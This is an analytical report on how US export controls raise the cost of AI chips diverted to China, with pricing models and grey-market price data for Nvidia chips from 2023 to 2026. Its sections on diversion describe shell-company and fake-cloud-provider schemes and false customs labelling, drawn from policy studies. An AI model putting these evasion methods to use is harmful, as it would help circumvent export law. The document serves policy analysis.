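# How export controls raise the cost of diverted AI chips: price premiums, waiting times and lost support

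## Diverted chips and the costs that export controls add to them

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or customers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most capable AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The main target is China. Many of the chips still arrive there because middlemen buy them lawfully elsewhere and send them on.

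Diversion means moving a controlled item to a buyer or country that the licence rules exclude, usually after a lawful first sale. A diverted chip is a controlled chip that reached its user this way, either on its own or inside a server. The trade in diverted chips inside China is a grey market rather than a black one because reselling them is generally not a crime under Chinese law.

Export controls that leak can still have an effect if they make the diverted chips more expensive. According to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, even if Chinese laboratories could still get enough chips for large-scale training, efforts to curb smuggling would "make these activities more costly".

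A buyer of diverted chips may pay more, wait longer and risk never receiving the goods. The buyer also goes without support, meaning warranty replacement, repair, firmware and licensed software updates, and technical help from the manufacturer or server maker. Together these make up the evasion cost, which is everything a diverted item costs its user beyond the lawful purchase. Its most visible part is the premium, the percentage by which the price of a diverted item exceeds the reference price. The reference price is the price of the same server on the same date where companies may sell it freely, normally the United States.

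### Chips and servers

Nearly all the AI chips discussed here are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. GPUs were originally built to draw images. Their many small arithmetic units carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. This makes them far better suited to AI than ordinary processors, because most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 of these chips and found that their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a new chip is about eleven times as fast as one five years older. Chips therefore lose value quickly, and a buyer whose chip arrives late has lost part of its useful life.

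Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and the H200, B200 and B300 followed. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

Buyers rarely want a bare chip, and GPUs are usually sold in servers that hold eight of them and the parts that link them. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) give two reasons why middlemen would also prefer these servers. The servers are ready to go into a data centre, and they contain the linking chips, which a buyer told them were even scarcer than the GPUs in 2023.

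### What the rules of 2022 and 2023 forbid

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) added two entries to the American list of controlled goods, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Anyone sending either to China, or transferring it within China, needs a licence. The bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it normally refuses them. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss them. The bureau therefore also covered foreign-made chips if certain American technology, software or equipment was used to make them and the seller knows that they are bound for China.

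The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical chips with slower links. The slower links put them below the data exchange threshold, and Chinese companies bought them lawfully for about a year.

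The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed, so a processing performance of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control. It also added a test for smaller chips, which covers any with a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. Without this second test, a buyer could have replaced each forbidden chip with several small ones. Sellers may ship a lower tier of chips to China after notifying the bureau, which then has 25 days to object.

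The 2023 rule also targeted diversion directly. The bureau extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Malaysia or Singapore. It generally presumes approval for the countries it added. It also began requiring a licence for deliveries anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries.

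Neither rule stops a Chinese company from renting remote access to chips, which means using them in another company's data centre over a network. In 2023 the bureau only asked for comments on how it might regulate remote access, and officials were still making rules on it in November 2026. The list of forbidden chips has also changed. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers abroad in return for a 25% fee on the sales, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

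### How a lawful sale becomes a diverted one

Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, divides the path of a diverted chip into four stages: the first purchase, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port, and transshipment through another country. The first purchase is the hardest stage because very few companies make the chips. Grunewald and Aird think large-scale theft or diversion before that sale is unlikely because Nvidia tracks its goods closely through its own supply chain, so someone has to place an order that looks normal.

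They describe two ways to divert chips. In one, middlemen set up many shell companies in several countries. Each poses as a business such as an AI start-up or a trading firm and orders a few servers from a local distributor. The middlemen then relabel the servers as uncontrolled goods, and a second shell company exports them to a trading company in China. In the other, the middlemen set up a real cloud provider, rent data centre space for it, order servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and send most of them on. The provider keeps some GPUs and rents them to real customers, so an inspector who visits will find a working business.

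Grunewald and Aird wrote just before the October 2023 rule and assumed that neither kind of sale needed a licence. That was already doubtful for parts of the Middle East, because Nvidia had disclosed in August 2023 that the US government had restricted A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries. Sales to Vietnam and a number of other countries have also needed a licence since the October rule. But both methods match what sellers in China later told journalists. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) collects this reporting and says that most of the sellers worked with several distributors, bought through overseas shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. One middleman reportedly handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s, which would be 300 servers with eight GPUs each.

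If the first sale needs no licence, Nvidia or the server maker has broken no law if it did not know where the goods were going. But American export rules forbid it to service or otherwise deal with the goods once it knows they were exported without a required licence. A user who diverts a server therefore gives up the manufacturer's support, even if the server is under warranty.

### Who pays for the checks

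From here on, compliance cost means only what lawful sellers and data-centre operators spend on licences, customer checks and records. Evasion cost includes what those checks cost somebody who has to get past them.

The official estimate of the compliance burden is small. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 2022 rule to produce 1,700 more licence applications a year, and its standard estimate for filling in one application is 29.4 minutes. That comes to 833 hours a year for the whole industry, or about five months of one person's working time. The estimate covers only the form, not researching the customer, consulting a lawyer or visiting the data centre. In comments on the rule, which the bureau summarised a year later, companies predicted a much larger burden. One foresaw "dramatic increases" in cost, with tens of millions of separate items to mark or analyse. Another expected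 smaller firms to refuse legitimate business out of caution. These commenters had an interest in a looser rule, and they were writing about chip-making equipment as well as chips. Neither the official figures nor the comments give a usable estimate of what a server maker spends on checking one buyer.

A check's value against diversion depends on how much more trouble it makes for a middleman than for an honest buyer. An honest buyer can answer a question about the end user in an email, while a middleman needs a front company with an address, a website and a believable reason to want GPUs, and perhaps a data centre for a bulk order. If someone exposes the front, the middleman loses part of that investment.

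Random inspection is the clearest example of a cheap check that could have a large effect. CNAS proposed that the US government keep a register of exported chips and call in a few at random for inspection. If S chips are abroad and N of them are missing, the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S). With a million chips abroad and 10,000 missing, 229 inspections give a 90% chance. CNAS estimated that the programme would cost about $11 million a year. Lawful owners would occasionally have to post a GPU to a government office, while anyone who had sent thousands of registered chips to China would have to expect discovery within months, or buy chips that were not on the register.

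Paperwork that a shell company can fill in as easily as anyone else raises compliance costs but leaves evasion costs about the same. The added compliance costs do not show up in the premium, because sellers pass them on to all their customers, which makes them part of the reference price.

### The four parts of a premium

Suppose a server costs 100 in the United States and 150 in Shenzhen. The extra 50 can cover transport, concealment, taxes and compensation for the middlemen's risk, and it can also reflect scarcity.

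The cost of moving and concealing chips includes freight, false papers, shell companies, staff and bribes. Freight costs almost nothing. Grunewald and Aird put the weight of an eight-GPU H100 server at 123 kilograms and calculate that a large aircraft could carry about 550 of them. Six flights would carry 25,000 chips, which they consider enough for one leading AI laboratory. The other expenses are larger. They estimate that a middleman would have to charge at least $4,700 per chip to break even with the shell-company method and $580 with the cloud front. For an even mix of A100s and H100s, these charges raise the cost of the chips by 25% and 3.2% respectively.

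These numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval around the 25% estimate runs from 0.4% to 2,400%, and the two researchers say their inputs rest "mostly on our intuitions". Still, shell companies and false labels cost about the same whichever chip is shipped, so this part of the premium should shrink in percentage terms as chips get more expensive. The same $4,700 adds 47% to the price of a $10,000 A100 but only 14% to that of a $35,000 H100.

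Risk compensation is the part that pays middlemen for the chance of seizure, loss or prison. The standard treatment goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) modelled an offender as somebody who weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and the severity of punishment. Applied to a middleman, this gives a lowest acceptable price. Say he buys a server for P, spends c on moving it, and faces a probability q that the authorities catch him, in which case he loses the server and suffers a penalty that he values at f. He breaks even at a price of

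(P + c + q × f) / (1 − q)

In an invented example with P = 100, c = 3, a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty worth twice the server, the break-even price is 119, of which 16 is compensation for risk. Doubling the chance of being caught to 10% raises the price to 137, while doubling the penalty instead raises it only to 129. The chance has the larger effect because losing the server is already a large part of the punishment, and a higher chance of being caught increases that expected loss while a larger penalty does not.

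Nobody outside the trade knows how large q is, but several facts suggest that it was low, at least until 2024. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security carried out about 1,000 checks on end users in 2021, covering every kind of controlled good. A later CNAS study found that smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. It also put the likely profits in just three reported chip cases at about $140 million, compared with roughly $55 million a year for the bureau's enforcement work. The profit figure is limited evidence, however, because reporters hear about the deals that went through, and those have to look profitable enough to make up for the ones that fail.

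Economists have studied how enforcement raises prices most closely in the market for illegal drugs. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, in *Risks and Prices* (1986), argued that drug enforcement works mainly by making dealers charge for risk, and that seizures at the border do little to the street price. Drugs are cheap to replace at the point of import, and most of the final price builds up later, as each dealer inside the country adds a charge for the danger of prison. Chips differ on both points. They are expensive from the start, so a smuggler loses a lot when a shipment is seized, and they carry little legal risk once inside China, so resellers there have little danger to charge for. Any compensation for risk in a chip's price should therefore come almost entirely from the stages outside China, which are also the stages that American investigators and the governments they work with can reach.

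Tax is the simplest part of the premium and often goes unmentioned. China charges value-added tax on imports, 13% on most goods, while American price quotations normally leave out sales tax. A server that enters China with a proper tax invoice may therefore carry a 13% premium that has nothing to do with export controls. A server declared as toys may escape most of the tax, and the middleman can use the saving to offset his other costs. Price quotations seldom specify whether they include the tax.

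The rest of the premium is scarcity rent, which exists because supply is short and comes on top of the cost of moving the goods and bearing the risk. In the invented case, a break-even price of 119 and a market price of 150 leave a rent of 31, if the middleman pays no tax. Grunewald and Aird warn that their estimates leave this rent out, and that middlemen "could in fact charge far more" than they need to break even.

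Jagdish Bhagwati and Bent Hansen's *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (1973) helps explain how large the rent can get. It treats smuggling as a way to avoid a tariff. The smuggler uses more labour and transport per unit than the lawful trader but saves the duty, so smuggling is profitable as long as the extra expense is less than the duty. The lawful price including duty therefore caps what a smuggler can charge. A ban removes that cap, because when no H100 is lawfully on sale in China at any price, only the chip's value to the buyer and the cost of the next best alternative limit the smuggler's price. A lawful channel partly restores the cap, as the December 2025 decision on the H200 could for customers who win approval and can get delivery. If anyone can enter the trade, high rents attract more middlemen until competition eliminates the rents. They last only where something else is scarce,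 such as contacts who can get an allocation of servers.

Enforcement directly raises the first two parts, because more checks force smugglers to use more elaborate fronts and make them more likely to be caught. Demand for Nvidia's chips in China has been strong, which raises the scarcity rent. Of the 22 notable AI models that CNAS counted as developed wholly in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips for training. A larger supply of lawful substitutes lowers the rent. Grunewald and Aird guessed that almost no A100s and H100s would have been diverted in 2023 if there had been enough A800s and H800s to meet demand.

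Scarcity rent and the cost of risk are not fully separate. Enforcement also creates scarcity rent when it intercepts or deters part of the supply. Growing demand can lower the risk on each shipment, because the same number of inspectors must cover more shipments. Where the rent is already large, a rise in risk may not change the price at all. If the market price is 150 and the break-even price rises from 119 to 137, middlemen still make money on every server. They may earn less, but the buyer notices nothing until some of them quit and fewer servers arrive.

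### The cost of a usable server-hour

The price of a server is only part of what its user pays for, which is hours of computing. One can put the other evasion costs on the same scale by working out the cost of an hour in which the server is there, running and not yet obsolete:

E = (P(1 + m) + F) / (a × (T − L) × 8,760)

Here P is the reference price, m is the premium, and F is what the user spends on repairs. In the denominator, a is the share of the time that the server works, T is the number of years from order to obsolescence, L is the lead time (the number of years from order to delivery), and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Because T is counted from the order date, a longer lead time leaves the server with fewer useful years.

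As an example with invented figures, suppose P is 100, the premium 50%, repairs 5, the working share 0.95, the useful life 5 years and the lead time 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The diverted server then costs 155 in total and provides 39,946 working hours. A lawful buyer pays 100, with no repairs or delay, for a server that works 98% of the time and so provides 42,924 hours. Each diverted hour costs about 1.67 times as much as a lawful one. The premium alone would make it 1.5 times as much. Repairs, stoppages and waiting each add another 3% or 4%, and these increases multiply.

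Changing one figure at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Change to the invented example | Diverted hour as a multiple of the lawful hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67 |
| No premium | 1.13 |
| Premium of 100% | 2.20 |
| Lead time of half a year | 1.78 |
| Server works 80% of the time | 1.98 |
| Useful life of 3 years for both servers | 1.71 |

A server that stands idle one day in five does more damage than an extra three and a half months of waiting. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100s fail per year in heavy use. It multiplied the manufacturer's figure of just under 1% by five, because GPUs in an older American supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification implied. The estimate is rough because that ratio comes from different hardware. If it is right and failures are independent, an eight-GPU server has about a one in three chance of losing at least one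 GPU in any year, and its owner should expect two failures over five years. These failures are a nuisance for an owner with a warranty, but without one the harm depends on whether somebody nearby can repair the machine and how long they take.

The formula omits electricity, buildings and staff, which cost about the same for both servers. Including them would bring the ratio closer to 1. The formula also assumes that every server paid for arrives, and accounting for losses would raise the ratio. Finally, the example assumes that the lawful buyer doesn't wait. If that buyer also waited ten weeks, the ratio would fall to 1.60. Only the delay beyond the lawful buyer's wait counts as an evasion cost, and in a general shortage that extra delay may be small.

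### Why a premium is hard to read

The premium rises when enforcement becomes more effective, but also when demand for chips grows. A high premium may therefore be evidence that the controls work, but the price alone is not enough to tell which of the two has happened. In the invented case, a price of 150 is consistent with a 5% chance of capture and a rent of 31, or with a 10% chance and a rent of 13.

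In 2023, for example, prices for Nvidia's chips in China rose sharply, but the export controls of October 2022 were not necessarily the cause. According to CNAS, buyers also waited more than half a year for chips just below the control thresholds, which anyone could legally sell to them, so they didn't have to pay a middleman for taking a risk. Chips were also scarce outside China, so a reference price taken from a manufacturer's list could be too low, if an American customer without a standing order could not have bought at that price.

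In principle, quantities could show whether enforcement or growing demand raised the price, since enforcement reduces the number of chips that arrive and growing demand increases it. But the quantities are hidden. The 2025 CNAS study gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips diverted to China in 2024, which is too wide to show whether the flow rose or fell from one year to the next. Even good figures for both price and quantity would leave open what buyers spent in total, which depends on how sharply they cut back when prices rise.

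Price patterns offer partial evidence of whether enforcement or a shortage is raising prices. A price that jumps within days of an arrest or a new rule, while prices elsewhere don't change, points to enforcement. So does a premium on diverted chips that grows while lawful chips of similar power don't become more expensive in China. It also helps to compare the spot price, for a server in stock now, with the forward price, agreed now for delivery weeks later. If the spot price is much higher, traders probably expect a temporary shortage to ease, whereas a lasting rise in risk should raise both prices.

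All of this requires knowing what buyers actually paid, and such prices are rare. Most grey-market figures are asking prices that sellers gave to reporters. Sellers have reasons to name a high figure, and bargaining usually brings it down. Online listings are no more reliable. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, the numbers implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS's researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may be offering the same server, or one that neither has yet bought. Some quotations include tax, delivery or a private repair guarantee and others don't, so two quotations for the same model can differ by 10% or 20% even without any effect from export controls.

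## Resale prices of A100, H100, B200 and H200 chips in China, 2023 to early 2026

### Single A100s in Shenzhen, 2023

Some of the earliest recorded grey-market prices come from SEG Plaza, an electronics market in Shenzhen. *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Inquirer Business, 2023) reports that in June 2023 two vendors there told Reuters they could supply small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each. That was double the usual price, which implies a reference price of about $10,000 and a premium of about 100%. Ivan Lau, who wanted two to four A100s for his Hong Kong start-up, received quotes of HK$150,000 ($19,150) per card. The sellers told him the cards came with no warranty or support.

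Ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China told the reporters that small numbers of A100s were easy to get, but only one could supply H100s, which had been on the market since March. The $20,000 figure is based on two asking prices and one buyer's quotations, all for a handful of cards. Some vendors warned that sellers often passed off refurbished chips as A100s.

The cost of evading the controls probably explains little of this premium. The vendors obtained surplus stock from large American customers or imported chips through companies in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. CNAS notes that Chinese sellers could also have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 ban. A seller who had done so would have had no evasion costs, but could have charged as much as one who had set up a company in Singapore.

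The A800 was also still legal in June 2023 and differed from the A100 only in its slower links between chips. Those links matter little to a buyer of two to four cards, so Lau would have had no good reason to pay double for A100s if he could have bought A800s at the normal price. But large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba were buying Nvidia's legal variants in bulk and waiting times were long, so most of the 100% premium was probably due to scarcity.

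Servers built on the A100 roughly tripled in price in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, had thought the premiums could collapse once many of the start-ups behind the demand left the market, but demand for the A100 lasted longer than that suggests.

### H100 orders in 2024

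By 2024 brokers were handling orders for thousands of chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling volumes by the research institute Epoch AI, gives both the cost and the resale value of two H100 deals. A broker called Mike handled 4,800 chips that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. A trader called Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips that cost about $50 million and had a resale value of $103 million, a premium of 106%.

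The resale prices in Mike's and Zhou's deals are similar, at about $47,900 and $51,500 per chip. The Information reported a third order in August 2024, from an electric appliance company that wanted 300 servers for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The premiums of 28% for Mike and 106% for Zhou differ almost entirely because the cost used as the reference price is $37,500 per chip in Mike's deal and $25,000 in Zhou's.

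The lower cost, $50 million, is the less reliable one. Epoch AI lists it as approximate, in a column for manufacturers' prices, so it looks like an estimate rather than a sum that Zhou reported paying. *With Smugglers and Front Companies, China Is Skirting American A.I. Bans* (Swanson and Fu, 2024) describes photographs and a message as evidence for a matching deal of more than 2,000 chips. In the message, the trader and his supplier arranged an April delivery for $103 million. That may therefore be what the trader paid his supplier, in which case his own customer paid more.

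A sale inside the United States gives some idea of the right reference price. In October 2024 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who later pleaded guilty in a smuggling case, bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. A baseboard is the circuit board that holds and connects a server's eight GPUs. Lenovo believed this was an ordinary domestic sale, so $180,000 per board is a reasonable American price for that date. A complete server also needs processors, memory, storage and network cards. Epoch AI's figure implies $200,000 per server, which would leave $20,000 for these other parts, probably too little. The $300,000 in Mike's deal may be too high if it already includes a distributor's markup.

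The table shows what happens to the premiums if a server cost $250,000, halfway between the two figures.

| H100 order, 2024 | Resale price per eight chips | Listed cost per eight chips | Premium on listed cost | Premium if a server cost $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips for $230 million | $383,000 | $300,000 | 28% | 53% |
| 2,400 chips for $120 million | $400,000 | none | unknown | 60% |
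| About 2,000 chips for $103 million | $412,000 | $200,000 | 106% | 65% |

The choice of reference price also explains an apparent disagreement between researchers. CNAS concluded from press reports that smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than chips bought lawfully in the United States, while Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Both relied heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. The CNAS conclusion is defensible if the reference price is $300,000, and Epoch AI's is defensible if it is $200,000. A premium of 50% to 65% seems the best guess, but three deals are too few to establish it.

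The difficulty of a deal doesn't seem to have affected its price much. For the $120 million order, a broker in Malaysia set up a shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the servers installed there. The price per chip was still within 5% of the other two. Based on the listed costs, the markups were about $10,400 per chip in Mike's deal and $26,500 in Zhou's, well above the $4,700 that Grunewald and Aird estimated a middleman using shell companies would need to break even. Their estimate is very rough, but much of the difference could be scarcity rent and compensation for risk.

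Invoices from the following year suggest that prices had fallen. In May and June 2025, Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, invoiced a subsidiary in Shenzhen for 308 servers, totaling $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The average was $299,000 per server, about a quarter less than in the 2024 orders. Of the 308 servers, 276 were a Supermicro model that holds eight H100s or H200s, and 32 were a Dell model that can hold several kinds of chip. Tax invoices are better evidence than a vendor's quotation, but a company can charge its own subsidiary any price, and Sharetronic offered servers as collateral for some of its loan applications. Sharetronic told Bloomberg that all its equipment came through legal channels.

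### B200 servers in mid-2025

The evidence is stronger for the B200, which is a generation newer than the H100 and H200, because it includes sales contracts. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, examined dozens of them for the Financial Times, along with company filings and accounts from people who knew the deals. In July 2025 an eight-GPU B200 server cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000), about 50% above the average American price for similar products. The price had fallen from more than 4 million yuan in mid-May, when B200s first became available in China in large numbers.

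Wu and Olcott don't state the American price, but a 50% premium implies that it was about $280,000 to $326,000. If American customers actually paid $400,000, the premium was only 5% to 22%. Tax may also explain part of the premium. Lawyers told the newspaper that the trade is legal in China only if someone pays the border tariffs. If the Chinese prices included 13% value-added tax and the American ones didn't, the 50% premium falls to 33% before tax.

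Sales of B200s and other restricted chips came to more than $1 billion in about three months. One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for close to $400 million of this. At 3 to 4 million yuan per server, that is roughly 700 to 950 servers, which fits the report that the company had received at least two shipments of a few hundred each.

The fall in price between May and July is better evidence of what caused the premium than the size of the premium is. If the American price stayed the same, the premium in mid-May was at least 71% to 100%. Suppose that there was no scarcity rent, that moving a chip cost $4,700, and that being caught meant losing the server and paying a penalty of twice its price. By the break-even formula, the chance of being caught would have to be 16% to 22% in May and 11% in July to justify the premiums. There is no sign that smuggling became that much safer in two months,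 and Malaysia, one of the middlemen's transit countries, tightened its export rules in July. A better explanation is that more servers arrived and the scarcity rent shrank. One distributor said that there was no shortage.

In the same data, the premium fell in percentage terms, from about 100% on a $10,000 A100 in 2023 to about 50% on a B200, but the markup rose from about $10,000 per chip to between $17,000 and $21,000. A fixed smuggling cost would add the same number of dollars to every chip, so at least part of what middlemen charge seems to grow with the value of the goods. Scarcity rent and compensation for the risk of losing a shipment would both grow this way.

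A Chinese data centre operator told the newspaper that the controls create "just inefficiency and huge profits for the risk-taking middlemen". But the controls also affected who could buy the chips. Leading Chinese AI companies with business abroad could not legally order diverted B200s or install them in their own data centres. The main buyers were independent data centre operators, which then sold computing services, and smaller companies with looser compliance requirements. Companies that the United States had blacklisted also bought them.

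### The H20 as a lawful alternative

A lawful alternative should limit what smugglers can charge, and US policy on the H20 provides a rough test. Nvidia designed this chip for China to comply with the October 2023 rules. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement that stopped its sale. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the government would allow sales again. Nvidia later agreed to give the government a share of the revenue. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards* (2026) implies that this share was about 15%, in a comparison with later terms.

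The large-scale B200 trade began soon after the April ban. Gate of the Era was founded only in February, when speculation about a ban was growing. But B200s were also new at the time, and some would probably have reached China even if the H20 had stayed legal. The July reversal gives clearer evidence of the ban's effect. Several distributors told Wu and Olcott that grey-market sales of B200s and other restricted chips then dropped noticeably, even though the prospect of stricter controls in Southeast Asia led some buyers to rush their orders. One said that people were "weighing their options now H20 is available again".

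The H20 could compete with the B200 or even the H100, despite a much lower peak speed, because chips rarely run at their peak and the shortfall depends on the work. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, with the combined peak speed of about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than the roughly $50,000 that a diverted H100 cost in 2024.

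CNAS assumes that an H20 reaches 60% of its peak speed in training and an H100 reaches 40%. For inference (running a finished model), it assumes 80% for the H20 and 12% for the H100, because the H100 sits idle for much of that time while data arrives from its memory. Under these assumptions, H20s with the same useful speed as one H100 cost about $55,000 for training and about $12,000 for inference.

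On these assumptions, a company that mainly wanted to run models had little reason to pay a smuggler while it could buy H20s, but one that wanted to train large models still did. The $55,000 for H20s probably covers only the chips, while the price of a diverted H100 includes its share of a server, so the comparison for training favours the H20 too much. The same distributor said that "there will always be demand for the most cutting-edge stuff". A lawful chip can therefore draw many customers away from the grey market without capping the price at a low level for those who remain.

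It is harder to tell whether the return of the H20 also lowered the price. The price of B200 servers had fallen from its May level by late July, but Wu and Olcott don't say how much of the fall came after Huang's announcement. There was also little time to observe an effect, because the Chinese authorities effectively halted H20 purchases around August. The Information reported that regulators had cited alleged security concerns and that Nvidia told its suppliers to suspend production. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether grey-market sales recovered afterwards.

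### American approval of the H200 and China's response

The H200 should have been a better test than the H20 because it is about six times as powerful. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The US government published the rule on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, so they had to pass through the country on their way from Taiwan. The government collected its 25% payment as a tariff when they entered.

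Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). If that price included the whole tariff, a buyer would have paid the US government $5,400 per chip, slightly more than Grunewald and Aird thought a middleman needed for his shell companies.

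China blocked the sales almost at once. In early January, officials reportedly told technology companies to pause their orders (Nusca 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). A week later, customs officers told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials warned companies to buy them only when necessary. One person who knew of the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". The government gave no reason. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* examines Chinese discussions of the H200, in which one common worry was that Chinese AI would again depend on a supply that the US government could cut off at will.

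Later in January, some buyers who urgently needed GPUs turned to the grey market. A server with eight H200s cost about 2.3 million yuan ($330,000) there, 50% above Nvidia's official list price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026). The figure comes from a single reseller, who spoke to the South China Morning Post and had received only a couple of inquiries in the previous two days.

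This 50% premium is also not directly comparable with those on the A100 and B200 because it is measured against the Chinese list price. It implies a list price of about $220,000 per server, close to the cost of eight chips at $27,000 each. If the list price covered only the chips and their baseboard, and the rest of the server was worth $40,000, the premium on comparable goods was 27%. If instead the list price was for a full server and Nvidia had added the entire 25% tariff to its American price, the premium over that price was 88%.

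Actual purchases suggest lower prices, though they covered a mixture of chips. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. That is about $30,000 per chip, compared with $41,000 per chip in the H200 server.

### How much of the H200 premium came from Beijing

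American controls alone can't account for the January price, because the United States had just agreed to license the same chip. China's restrictions could have raised it too. Some companies whose lawful orders were blocked turned to the grey market, which added to demand. The restrictions also made it riskier to bring chips across the border, where Chinese authorities had generally not stopped restricted chips before.

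Comparing prices before and after Beijing's restrictions gives a low estimate of their share of the premium. Sharetronic's servers, most of which held H100s or H200s, averaged $299,000 in mid-2025. The January quotation was $31,000 higher, which is 28% of the $110,000 gap between the grey-market price and the list price. The true effect may be larger, because the price of an H200 server would normally have fallen over those months, or smaller, because the mid-2025 average may include cheaper H100 servers. The 28% figure is rough because it rests on one invoice to a subsidiary and one reseller's quotation.

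The high estimate is nearly the whole premium. If China had let the chips in, a company with American approval could have bought at the list price and would have paid a smuggler extra only to avoid waiting. Some would have paid it, since there were orders for two million chips and a stock of 700,000. Companies without American approval would still have needed the grey market, but with less competition for its supply. The January prices don't narrow the range further.

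Events later in 2026 suggest that China's restrictions mattered a great deal. The first H200s arrived in August under import licences that China issued case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 H200s were then held in Hong Kong without permission to cross the border, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia confirmed that it was no longer shipping H200s and related licensed products to China, but didn't explain why. Its sales of these products to China had been $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

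H200s stayed expensive on the mainland despite the stock in Hong Kong. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that the result of a university tender on 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. This is 52% more than the price per chip in the January server quotation. A purchase of two cards is a poor guide to the price of a large order, and American prosecutors had also reduced the supply of diverted chips by breaking up several smuggling networks. But the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, whose main obstacle to using the chips held in Hong Kong was the Chinese import licence.

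## The price of a B300 server in China, late 2025 to December 2026

The eight-GPU B300 server allows a better comparison of prices over time because journalists asked traders about it repeatedly for a year, while most of the other prices so far are isolated figures for different chips. American rules also barred its sale to China throughout that year, whereas the H200's price there reflects restrictions by two governments. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 chip in September 2025. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can perform 14,000 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, a format that gives up precision for speed and suits inference.

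The price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan to about 22 million in about a year. Published American prices for similar servers range from $400,000 to $1.2 million, so the Chinese premium in late November 2026 could be from 174% to 721%.

### Spot prices in China

Reuters reported in April 2026 that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, up from about 4 million yuan in late 2025, according to four industry sources. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the article. In June, traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million yuan, up from 4 million six months earlier. The fullest account of those interviews is *美管制難擋中企強勁需求 輝達AI晶片黑市價翻倍*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

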